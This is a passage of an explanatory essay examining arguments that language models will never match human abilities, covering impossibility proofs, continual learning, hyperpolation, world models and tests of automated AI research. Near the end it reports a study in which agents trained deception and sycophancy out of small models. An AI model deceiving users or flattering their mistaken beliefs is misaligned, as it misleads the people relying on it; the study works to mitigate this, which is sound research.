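The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which. Computer scientists already knew that this problem is intractable. In outline, the argument is:

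1. Suppose a fast method could learn human-like behaviour from samples.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give samples to the method.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. If it clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there isn't one.
4. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible on the usual assumptions. So no such method exists.

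Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They know that this sounds odd given how impressive current systems are. They answer that these systems don't perform at a human level and that their performance can't scale up.

### The same proof applied to photographs

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. The first step assumes a method that learns from human behaviour. The second applies it to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with human behaviour, which the assumption doesn't cover. The proof needs a method that can learn from any data a fast program could generate. It shows that no such method exists, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the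 1980s.

Guerzhoy also applies what amounts to a backward test. The proof doesn't depend on the data being about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

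Another problem is that even GPT-2 cleared the proof's low bar, if the text so far counts as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. It was far more likely than a random choice from the dictionary to pick a word that a person might have written. This isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because intractability is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and GPT-2 succeeded with texts of ordinary length. But for the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out success in situations of the complexity that people actually face.

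Guerzhoy considers some ways to repair the proof, such as claiming that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. He replies that it has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and people rarely produce meaningless strings. A learning method can also have built-in assumptions that suit its data, like those of the first networks to do well on ImageNet.

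Another possible repair is to point out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results look random. Someone could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and no model could learn to predict the output. But another person couldn't predict it either, so failing to predict it wouldn't put a model below human ability. When people do more ordinary calculations on paper, the written steps can go into the training data and make the method easier to learn.

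The original team doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy. Before Guerzhoy wrote, van Rooij stressed online that the proof covers only data that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows a huge amount of data that no human would produce. In a 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest still maintain that AI systems "cannot scale".

The researchers also make a point that the flaw in the proof doesn't affect. In a notice from Radboud University, they compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. They are right that a good prediction isn't an explanation, and a model that talks like a person may teach us little about how people think. But sailors could still rely on the tables, so the comparison gives no reason to expect models to perform badly.

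Guerzhoy has shown only that this proof leaves open whether machines can learn human-like behaviour, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they can. To repair the proof, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to prove things about, which no one has.

### Can anyone model a complex system?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because brains and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can describe only partially. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), Rapaport reconstructs their argument in eight steps. The main ones are that human-level AI requires a software emulation of the brain, that such an emulation requires a predictive mathematical model, and that nobody can make such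 a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely most on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average result is a gain of 5% per round, but one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9. If a gambler starts with £100, the average across all possible outcomes after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but a typical gambler would have 52 pence.

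Machine learning has mathematical guarantees that a model which does well on its training data will also do well on later data, but they assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails because human life isn't ergodic and keeps producing new situations.

The guarantees indeed don't apply, but that doesn't mean models must fail, and they often do well without them. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with truly new material will show machines failing at "token sequences that are absent from their training material", and think the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* already show this. But models often handle new sequences. Almost any paragraph a user types is one, and Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems weren't in its training data either.

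Their book also claims, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. That claim now looks wrong. ChatGPT came out within months, and in 2023 even Rapaport, who thought it understood nothing, said that it arguably did generate such responses.

Rapaport's main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith use "cannot" in two senses. It might mean that no known mathematics can model a complex system, or that no possible mathematics could. They claim the second but give evidence mostly for the first, including the opinions of famous physicists. Rapaport contrasts this with Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and in 2026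 they still write that they "do not think" the human mind can create the necessary mathematics.

Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs a perfect model. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas. Self-driving cars can be worth using without being mathematically safe, as long as they cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People also usually manage with incomplete models of the world.

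Rapaport objects to the claim that no machine could ever be intelligent, so someone could accept all his objections and still predict that language models will never reach a given capability. He wrote in 2023 that they lacked a real ability to remember, reason or make plans, and he expected general AI to need other methods as well.

Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their essay on flawed benchmarks, including a widely used programming test in which many problems had faulty marking. But they say plainly that bad tests don't prove their thesis, a point many sceptics get wrong. Models may still have an ability even if a test overstates how well they perform.

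### Brains as physical systems

People often reply to arguments like these that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed a precise version of the second premise for quantum computers.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but object that Deutsch's principle is only a conjecture. They add that it assumes someone knows the equations and the starting state, which for a brain would mean measuring about 10<sup>26</sup> particles. They also argue that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, so it couldn't forecast an open-ended world.

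The first two objections are good reasons not to expect anyone to build AI by simulating a brain atom by atom. The third is weak, because a person's life is also only one possible course of events, and people can't forecast the world either. A simulation that behaved as one person might have would already have human-level intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith also say that brains respond well to new situations without preparation. If so, brains must have some way of coping with a non-ergodic world, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why no machine could use it.

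Guerzhoy makes a different argument from the brain. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, and a physical process on Earth produced them anyway, then either P = NP or something astronomically unlikely happened. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept that the unlikely event happened.

His own point about worst cases gives a simpler answer. Intractability describes how difficulty grows across a family of problems, and evolution solved only one of them. A program that satisfies every clause in one long list shows that the list wasn't one of the hard ones, which casts no doubt on P ≠ NP. In the same way, the existence of people suggests that producing human-level intelligence wasn't one of the hard cases, at least for evolution.

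This still doesn't show that a language model can reach the capability. Evolution didn't work by predicting text, and it had hundreds of millions of years. A child is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Someone who argues that language models will never reach the capability can point to any of these differences, provided they explain why it matters for that capability.

### From a theorem to a forecast

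Anyone who uses a theorem to predict what models will do should ask these questions about it:

1. Is it about the worst case or the typical case? A worst-case theorem shows that some inputs will defeat every fast method. The forecaster has to show that such inputs come up in the work people want done. They do in cryptography, where designers choose hard problems on purpose.
2. Does it cover inputs of any size, or the sizes that occur in practice? In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially. People play on a board with 64 squares, and a computer beat the world champion on it in 1997.
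3. Does it rule out only exact success, or good approximations too? Chess programs still don't play perfectly, but they play better than any person. Håstad's theorem is unusual in limiting approximations as well.
4. Is it about a model on its own or a model with tools? Letting a model write out its working or run a program removes the limits on a single pass. It doesn't affect limits that apply to every computer. Tools can also change a learning problem, because a system that runs experiments isn't restricted to the data it started with.
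5. Would human brains fall under the same limit? If they would, the limit can't explain why models should fail at something people do. If they wouldn't, the forecaster should say what brains have that exempts them.

Mathematics supports some predictions that a model will never do something. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that has to answer in one token will never track the cups through shuffles of every length, unless experts are wrong about the limits of TC<sup>0</sup>. No model, with or without tools, will ever be able to tell for every program whether it eventually stops. But people can't do that either, and they still do research, so a prediction that models will never do research needs a different theorem.

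## What a difference in kind must establish

Most people who predict "never" rely on a distinction rather than a theorem. They say that models retrieve while people reason, or that models rearrange old ideas while people think of new ones, and that getting better at retrieving will never turn it into reasoning. Such an argument can be sound without mathematics, but it has to show more than that the two processes differ.

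A sound version of the argument can be made about a simple program that writes text by taking the last four words and adding the word that most often followed them in a large library. This program will never be able to read a novel and then answer questions about the first chapter, because the answers depend on words that came long before the last four. A bigger library would make its phrases more natural but wouldn't let it use earlier words. A short test is enough to find this limit, since the program already fails when the answer is ten words back.

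Call what a system has now its present ability, and what it would need for the target the missing ability. The argument about the program works because it meets five conditions:

1. Something other than the system's current successes and failures tells the two abilities apart.
2. The present ability accounts for everything the system has done so far.
3. The target needs the missing ability.
4. The training process can't produce the missing ability at any scale.
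5. Some task easier than the target would reveal that the ability is missing.

### How an argument fails without each condition

The argument is circular if the only evidence that two abilities differ in kind is that models succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose a critic says that models fail at certain tasks because they lack understanding, and the failures are the only evidence for this. When a model later succeeds at one of these tasks, the critic can decide that the task never required understanding. The four-word program's limit can be known without looking at its scores, because anyone can read the size of its window in the code.

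A critic's description of what models can do now has to account for their best results, not just their typical ones. A single real success outside that description shows that the barrier isn't where the critic put it, because models have already done what the critic says they never will. But a description that covers anything is too broad, as when "recall" has to include Astra's proofs.

People tend to assume that a task requires whatever abilities they use to do it, so it's easy to misjudge whether a model needs the ability it's missing. Deep Blue played chess in a different way from any person, examining around 200 million positions a second, and this difference in kind didn't stop it from beating the world champion. A critic has to show that the target capability can't be reached without the missing ability, not just that people rely on that ability.

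People most often skip the condition about training. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. In one run, a network saw half of a table and memorised it almost perfectly within about a thousand training steps, but did badly on the other half. The researchers kept training it on the same data, and after nearly a million steps it got the unseen half right too. Memorising a table and calculating its entries are very different abilities, yet more of the same training led from one to the other. A critic who examined the network early could have met every other condition and still been wrong to say that it would never get the unseen half right.

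Without an easier task that reveals the gap, the critic can't yet know whether the prediction is true. Failure at the target today is weak evidence, because people who expect models to succeed eventually also expect them to fail now.

### Degree and kind in animal minds

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals since 1871, when Darwin wrote that human minds differ from those of other animals in degree and not in kind. He still thought the difference was immense. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?*, quotes his remark that it would remain so even if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog over the wolf.

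Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human and animal minds differ in kind. Many animals can learn relations they can perceive, such as which member of the group dominates which. But they think only people can compare relations by the roles things play in them. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest doesn't look like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues find no good evidence that any other animal can do this.

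One objection is that animals pass tests of this kind. In one test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a pair of different objects, CD. If the sample is a pair of different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Researchers first reported success only in chimpanzees with language training, but apes and baboons without that training have since passed versions of the test, and pigeons have passed one that uses large arrays of objects.

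Penn and colleagues answer that an animal could pass by sensing how varied each display looks, without any concept of sameness. They cite an experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with arrays of 16 icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when the icons differed.

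Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains this odd pattern. Any set of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, two different icons have log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit, and sixteen different icons have log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits. An animal that compares variety will easily distinguish 4 bits from 0 but may struggle to distinguish 1 from 0.

The baboon study is a good model for critics of AI. It tested only two baboons, but the simpler ability explains both their successes and their failures, and an easy task separates it from the richer one. A critic who says a language model is "only matching patterns" should be able to name a task that separates pattern matching from the richer ability, as cutting sixteen icons to two did for the baboons.

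None of this rules out crossing the gap by gradual change. Christina Elmore separates Darwin's claim that animal and human minds are continuous from his claim that the human mind couldn't have evolved if they weren't. Penn and colleagues reject the first claim but don't accept the second. They say that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps and that all differences in biology are ultimately a matter of degree. They use "discontinuity" to mean a large gap in function between people and every other species alive today.

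The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf replied in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008; autapomorphies are traits found in only one lineage) that the gap between humans and other animals looks like a break because all our closest relatives have died out. He also thought it premature to attribute the whole gap to one trait. Penn and colleagues concede much of the point about extinction in a footnote. Language models are easier to study in this respect because developers have released a long series of them and researchers have tested many of the intermediate ones.

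*On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) argues that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals might show more of it if they had those experiences too. Penn and colleagues replied that even chimpanzees, dolphins and parrots with intensive training fall far short of an ordinary person. That is fair evidence about the training people have tried, but a critic who says "never" would need evidence about training that nobody has tried.

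Penn and colleagues also give sceptics about language models some support, because they doubt that a larger brain was enough to produce relational thought. They describe LISA, a computer model that adds a second system to a neural network. This system keeps track of who loves whom in "John loves Mary" by making the units for a person and a role fire at the same time. Because this was hard to build into a network, they expect human brains to differ from those of other primates in structure as well as size. If they are right, size alone wouldn't have turned an ape into a person. But evolution still did it, mostly by small steps, because it could change the brain's design as well as its size, and developers can change both in language models.

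### How small steps produce something new

Gradual improvement can look abrupt when a task has many parts. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right. At 50% accuracy per step, a system succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 80% it succeeds about 1% of the time, and at 99% about 82% of the time. Someone who saw only the final answers might think a new ability had appeared between 80% and 99%, although only the error rate per step had changed.

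Something new did appear in the arithmetic networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analyzed a similar network and found that it had learned to add by converting numbers into angles. This mechanism grew steadily while the network still did badly on unseen sums, and eventually caused its scores to improve suddenly.

So an ability that is different in kind may still be reachable by degrees, but gradual change can't necessarily reach everything. A mutation spreads only if the animals that carry it do well enough to breed, and training strengthens a mechanism only if it already improves predictions or earns rewards. If every path to an ability begins with changes that bring no such benefit, gradual improvement may never reach it. A critic who can show this has met the condition about training.

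### Byrnes on models that stop learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made an unusually careful argument of this kind about continual learning in March 2026. By continual learning he means permanent changes to a system's weights (its parameters) that give it new ways of understanding things, so storing a user's favourite colour in a file doesn't count. His examples include AlphaZero, which went from random play to expert play by practising against itself, and a 15-year-old who grows into a 35-year-old expert.

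Byrnes imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, and a transformer that learns to predict the program's moves as it improves over a million rounds. Someone then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes says that over the next 10 million moves, it won't go on to discover strategies beyond those in the play it learned from. The program improved by changing its weights millions of times. With its own weights frozen, the transformer would have to simulate that whole learning process with the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but he doesn't think a real transformer can.

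He says readers shouldn't conclude from his claim that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open how much today's models owe to imitation, and whether someone could build a system that keeps learning by updating a language model's weights. In such a system, the learning would come from the code that updates the weights, and his point about imitation would still hold.

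Several readers objected that models no longer only imitate. One argued that a reasoning model can write notes that help it with later steps, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations suited to itself, so that the notes would do much the same job as new weights. Byrnes replied that notes are just more text, and compared them to a linear algebra textbook. To someone who has never seen a matrix, each sentence connects one meaningless term to another. A model that can't learn as it goes has to make sense of all those terms again for every token it writes, and because it has a fixed number of layers, it can't build many new concepts on one another before producing that token.

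Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a suitable transformer can imitate any ordinary computer if it writes enough intermediate text. It could therefore write out the weights of another network and update them in that text. Byrnes grants this but considers it unrealistic, and the time required supports him. A million updates to a network with a million weights would mean writing at least a trillion tokens, which would take more than 30 years at 1,000 tokens a second. But a barrier based on time is a practical limit, and it holds only if there is no shortcut. The reader who raised the objection admitted that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it, but thought a shortcut plausible. In the terms of the previous section, Byrnes and this reader disagree about learnability.

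There is a little evidence about whether imitation can teach a system to learn. Readers cited studies in which an imitator seemed to outdo its teacher. Byrnes replied that if you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beat it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat the boss, not how to learn. One reader conceded that he had made this mistake when reading a graph. Another trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. Its training runs lasted only 50 steps, but it kept learning up to step 100. So imitation can pass on a very simple learning rule, though following such a rule is far simpler than inventing new strategies.

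The other main objection is that developers retrain their models. Each new model learns partly from what went well or badly with earlier ones, so a series of models can learn even if no single model does. Byrnes's definition allows for this, because the weights change. But he doubts that a closed group of models could think of useful new concepts and train them into their successors without human help. When a reader pointed to a recent system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, he noted that it relied on the proof checker Lean, whereas people had done mathematics for centuries without one. Otherwise he chose to wait and see.

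Retraining has become more practical than it once looked. Small networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic interference. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that large pretrained models forget much less, which is why developers can train them in several very different stages. These models are weaker at cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next one easier, as when a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another. Researchers are trying to improve this by having models write notes, generate their own study material and absorb long prompts into their weights. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document directly into a change in the model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, and the essay leaves open whether any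 combination of these methods will be enough.

Byrnes's argument does well on three of the five conditions. First, whether the weights change is a clear difference that doesn't depend on scores. Second, the ability models already have could explain a lot of what they do. Byrnes points out that they have read around 2 billion lines of code, which would take a person about a century of non-stop reading, so they may be able to do an eight-hour programming task by combining things they already know. Third, he proposes an early test in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, given several textbooks on the subject in its prompt, and asked questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. Nobody has run this experiment, which would be expensive but possible. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at Berkeley, complains that existing evaluations measure how smart agents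 are and not how much they learn, and is designing benchmarks that measure learning.

The argument is weaker at showing that the target capability requires continual learning. A group of models sealed off for a century would probably need it to invent whole new sciences. Proving an open theorem evidently doesn't require it, though, and the essay on continual learning says it isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. Byrnes gives a good reason to think imitation can't produce continual learning in a frozen model, but no comparable reason to doubt retraining, which is what developers do. The argument therefore supports his narrow claim. It doesn't support the claim that language models will never do research, which he didn't make.

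### Ord on directions missing from the data

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Toby Ord (2024) treats known examples as points in a space and distinguishes three ways of predicting a value at a new point. Interpolation covers the points between the examples, defined as the weighted averages Σ*a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Extrapolation allows any weights that add up to 1, including negative ones, so it reaches beyond the examples but only in directions in which they already vary. Hyperpolation covers all other points. If the examples all lie on a line in a plane, hyperpolation means predicting values at points off that line.

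This sounds impossible, but it can be done. Suppose the values along a line follow

*f*(*x*) = cos(√(*x*² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary until one notices that it is 20². Replacing it with *y*² gives

*f*(*x*, *y*) = cos(√(*x*² + *y*²)),

which describes circular ripples spreading from a centre. The original curve is a slice through the ripples, 20 units from the middle. The whole pattern is simpler than the slice, because it has no unexplained constant, and that is a reason to believe in it.

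Ord suggests that great originality in art and science is often of this kind. He counts quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry among the ideas that expanded science in new directions. In 2024, he thought poor hyperpolation was a big part of what limited AI models' creativity. He took their apparent lack of new results in maths or science as suggestive evidence, but made no claim about what they would never do.

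Models have since proved open Erdős problems, so that evidence is gone. But it isn't clear whether those proofs are hyperpolation, and the definition doesn't help much. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that in spaces with many dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the old ones unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, with 1,000 examples, the chance that a new one falls within their range on any single measurement is 999/1,001. The chance that it falls within their range on all of 1,000 independent measurements is only about 14%, and it is even less likely to lie between the examples in Ord's sense.

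Hyperpolation has the opposite problem. In a space of *d* dimensions, *d* + 1 examples are normally enough to cover every direction. A colour photograph with a million pixels consists of 3 million numbers, so after 3,000,001 suitably varied photographs, no new picture could count as hyperpolation, however original it was. With fewer photographs, almost every new picture would count, including another photograph of a cat already in the set. Ord suggests using instead the curved surface on which realistic examples lie, much as all mobile phones lie close to the surface of the Earth. This is sensible, but nobody knows the shape of this surface for mathematical ideas, so nobody can check whether a proof lies outside it.

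Ord's paper also gives good reasons not to treat hyperpolation as a permanent barrier. He points out that in Bayesian terms, interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation all use the same method. One starts with a range of possible functions, favours those that fit the data and were plausible to begin with, and uses them to make a prediction. On this account, hyperpolation is a different kind of question but doesn't obviously need a different kind of mechanism.

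Image-to-video models already predict the next few seconds from a single photograph, even though one frame contains no variation in time. They can do this because they were trained on many examples of a frame and what followed it. Ord says these models learn to generalise, whereas most systems learn a generalisation.

Evolution has also produced eyes, wings and brains from single-celled life. Ord explains that because DNA is a string of symbols, a random change to a few letters can specify a body unlike any that has existed. Natural selection then keeps what works, and further changes build on it. Human language can also express new ideas with existing symbols. One could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the ideas in that book. So a language model can easily write down an idea in a new direction, and the hard part is recognising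 a good one. In mathematics, a proof checker can help by confirming that a proof is correct, but it can't confirm that a new definition is worth having.

As a case for "never", hyperpolation does badly on the condition about training, and Ord himself supplies the counterexamples. It is also hard to tell whether present abilities cover the record. Hyperpolation does better on early tests. Ord asks whether any existing type of network could reconstruct the ripples from the slice, which would be easy to try, though models trained on his paper would need a different pattern. Some discoveries probably do need hyperpolation, even if most published research doesn't.

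### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun has an argument against language models that doesn't depend on accumulating errors. To act sensibly, he says, a system needs a world model, which predicts what would happen if it took a certain action, so that it can compare plans before trying any of them. People and animals learn to make these predictions mostly by watching and handling things. Text leaves out much of what they learn this way, because writers don't bother to explain what happens when you push a cup off a table. A system that predicts text learns how people describe the world, and LeCun thinks this won't give it a model it can plan with. He proposes learning from video instead, with a network that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details.

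Researchers can look for world models with a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact from a network's internal activity. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. A probe could still read the state of the board from the network's activity, with about 98% of squares correct. A probe might find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board.

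Simple linear probes had done much worse, which at first suggested that the network represented the board in a complicated way. Neel Nanda then found that the representation was simple. Linear probes worked well when he trained them to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a world model is missing, since the researcher may have tested for the wrong description.

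The best evidence on LeCun's side comes from tests of what models do when something unusual happens. Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the Potemkin study, and his colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One model gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its answers included physically impossible streets. When they forced the model to take a detour on about 1% of turns, the share of valid trips fell to around two-thirds. In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well, but adapting it to predict forces showed that it hadn't learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described its force predictions were nonsense and changed from one sample to another.

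These studies show that a model can predict well without a coherent model of the world, and critics can use them as Penn and colleagues used the two-icon test. But the studies don't rule out that prediction could produce one. A version of the taxi model trained by the same method on random routes, instead of efficient ones, handled detours much better, so the efficient routes were probably part of the problem. All these transformers were also small and specialised, with far less varied training than a commercial language model.

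Newer results count against a broad version of the claim. GPT-5 wrote a long plan for a set of lifts without using tools, which would be very hard to do without somehow tracking where the lifts and passengers were. LeCun could fairly answer that the planning problems came with a complete written description of the rules, which real kitchens and roads don't, but this limits his argument to targets where the rules aren't written down. Many current models also learn from images and some from video, so an argument about text doesn't automatically apply to them.

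Judged by the five conditions, LeCun's argument has a reasonable way to distinguish a usable model from a collection of good guesses. He can test for one with detours and interventions, which work on tasks much easier than the target. The Othello network is a problem for him because it learned a usable model of a very small world from sequences of moves alone. He has to explain why the physical world is different, and a plausible reason is how much text leaves out. A household robot may well need what he describes, but nobody has shown that a mathematician's work requires it.

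### Borrowing these arguments for a "never"

Suppose a critic borrows each argument to predict that language models will never do original research. None of the three was built for exactly that purpose, and they would score roughly as follows:

| Condition | Byrnes | Ord | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference beyond success and failure | Yes | Only in simple cases | Mostly |
| Present ability covers the record | Probably | Unclear | Not in small, formal worlds |
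| Research needs the missing ability | For new fields, perhaps | For some discoveries | Not shown |
| Training can't produce it | Only in a frozen imitator | No | Not shown |
| An easier task reveals the gap | Yes, but nobody has run it | Yes | Yes |

The row about training is the weakest for all three, and experiments could strengthen it. Researchers could repeat the linear algebra test with models of several sizes, some trained only to imitate and some also trained by reinforcement learning. If scores on the new questions stayed at zero while every other score rose, the critic would have evidence that this kind of training doesn't lead to the missing ability. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because scores on the disguised planning problems also stayed near zero until o1.

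### An ability that nobody can define yet

Some critics are convinced that models lack something but can't say exactly what. Tsvi, who debated timelines with Abram, is unusually open about this. When a reader asked what specific achievement would make him expect AGI sooner, he said he found such requests frustrating because he was interested in something he called understanding, which he grasped only "pre-theoretically". A model making an analogy or a valid deduction wouldn't impress him without more context, since a shallow process can produce those too.

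Tsvi did offer a test, which was to remove all mention of angular momentum from the training data and see whether the model could learn the concept from a few examples. But when another reader said a near-future reasoning model would probably pass, Tsvi said he wouldn't be very surprised either. He concluded that he had underspecified the example, because angular momentum has a long history and many connections to other ideas, and it isn't clear how much of that one would have to remove. Later he said it was plausible that models would form some new concepts in a limited way, but he would still be surprised if they produced large numbers of concepts as useful and interesting as the ones people produce.

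A vague distinction can still be real. Mathematicians could recognise a mechanical procedure long before Turing and others defined one in 1936, and the definition was useful because their earlier idea already corresponded to something real. But people have also been sure of distinctions that turned out to be unfounded, such as the one between living and ordinary chemistry, which was supposed to depend on a vital force.

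One can test such a sense without defining it. The critic looks at 20 new tasks before any model has tried them and predicts which ones the next model will fail. Someone guessing with even odds on each task would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The critic should also have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting failure on whatever takes people longest. A critic who did this repeatedly would deserve to be taken seriously, even without a theory.

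A good record of this sort would justify expecting the next model or two to fail, but it wouldn't justify "never". Nobody can show that a target capability requires an ability, or that training can't produce that ability, without saying what the ability is. Tsvi doesn't claim "never", and even though he can't define the ability, it gives him reasonable grounds to doubt confident predictions that AGI will come soon.

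## One prediction taken through every step

One such prediction is that language models will never carry out AI research without human direction. Models already do much of AI research, and many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that they will soon do all of it. Someone who defends the prediction has to find a barrier between doing much of the research and doing all of it.

### Fixing the claim

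"Language model" here means any system that uses a neural network, first trained to predict text, to make its decisions. The network may have had any further training, the software around it may give it tools, notes and copies of itself, and its developers may retrain it between projects. A narrower definition would leave out systems that AI companies are building.

"Carry out AI research" means starting from a broad area, such as making training cheaper, and ending with a new result that specialists think is worth having. Let's say "without human direction" means that people may choose the area, pay for the computing and stop the system if it does something dangerous, but can't choose the question, suggest an approach, point out that an approach is failing or pick out the best results.

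The bar could come from an existing scale. Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Anthropic uses a version of this scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at the top level would find a problem, decide what work it needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all with no human involved. But deployment shouldn't be part of the bar. A company might never let a system deploy its own work, however good its research was, and the prediction would then come true because of a safety policy.

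Peer review is another candidate, but AI systems have already passed it, and that settled little. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. The company Intology reported that a major language conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why such acceptances are weak evidence. Developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewing is very noisy. When the leading AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

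A fairer test would have the system register 20 projects before it starts, so that nobody can hide the failures. Independent specialists would rerun the main experiments. They would then review the 20 results alongside 20 unpublished papers from good human research groups, all rewritten in one format so that the style doesn't reveal the author. The system passes if the specialists accept at least half as many of its papers as human papers. Half is arbitrary, but fixing it now stops either side from moving it later. A claim that systems will "never" do this applies at any budget, so the judges should record what the system spends without capping it.

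### Research with a score and research without one

No system has taken this test, but two studies from the summer of 2026 come close to it in different ways. Both used Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score based on several benchmarks, and then tried again.

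For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents overtook the humans after 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human ideas.

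The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck helped. But the agents' leading methods also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so their gains weren't only luck.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that had no score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table has drifted away from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if they were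 reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand didn't expect it. However, the authors gave the two papers scores of two and one out of six, both of which mean rejection. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the conclusions unsupported.

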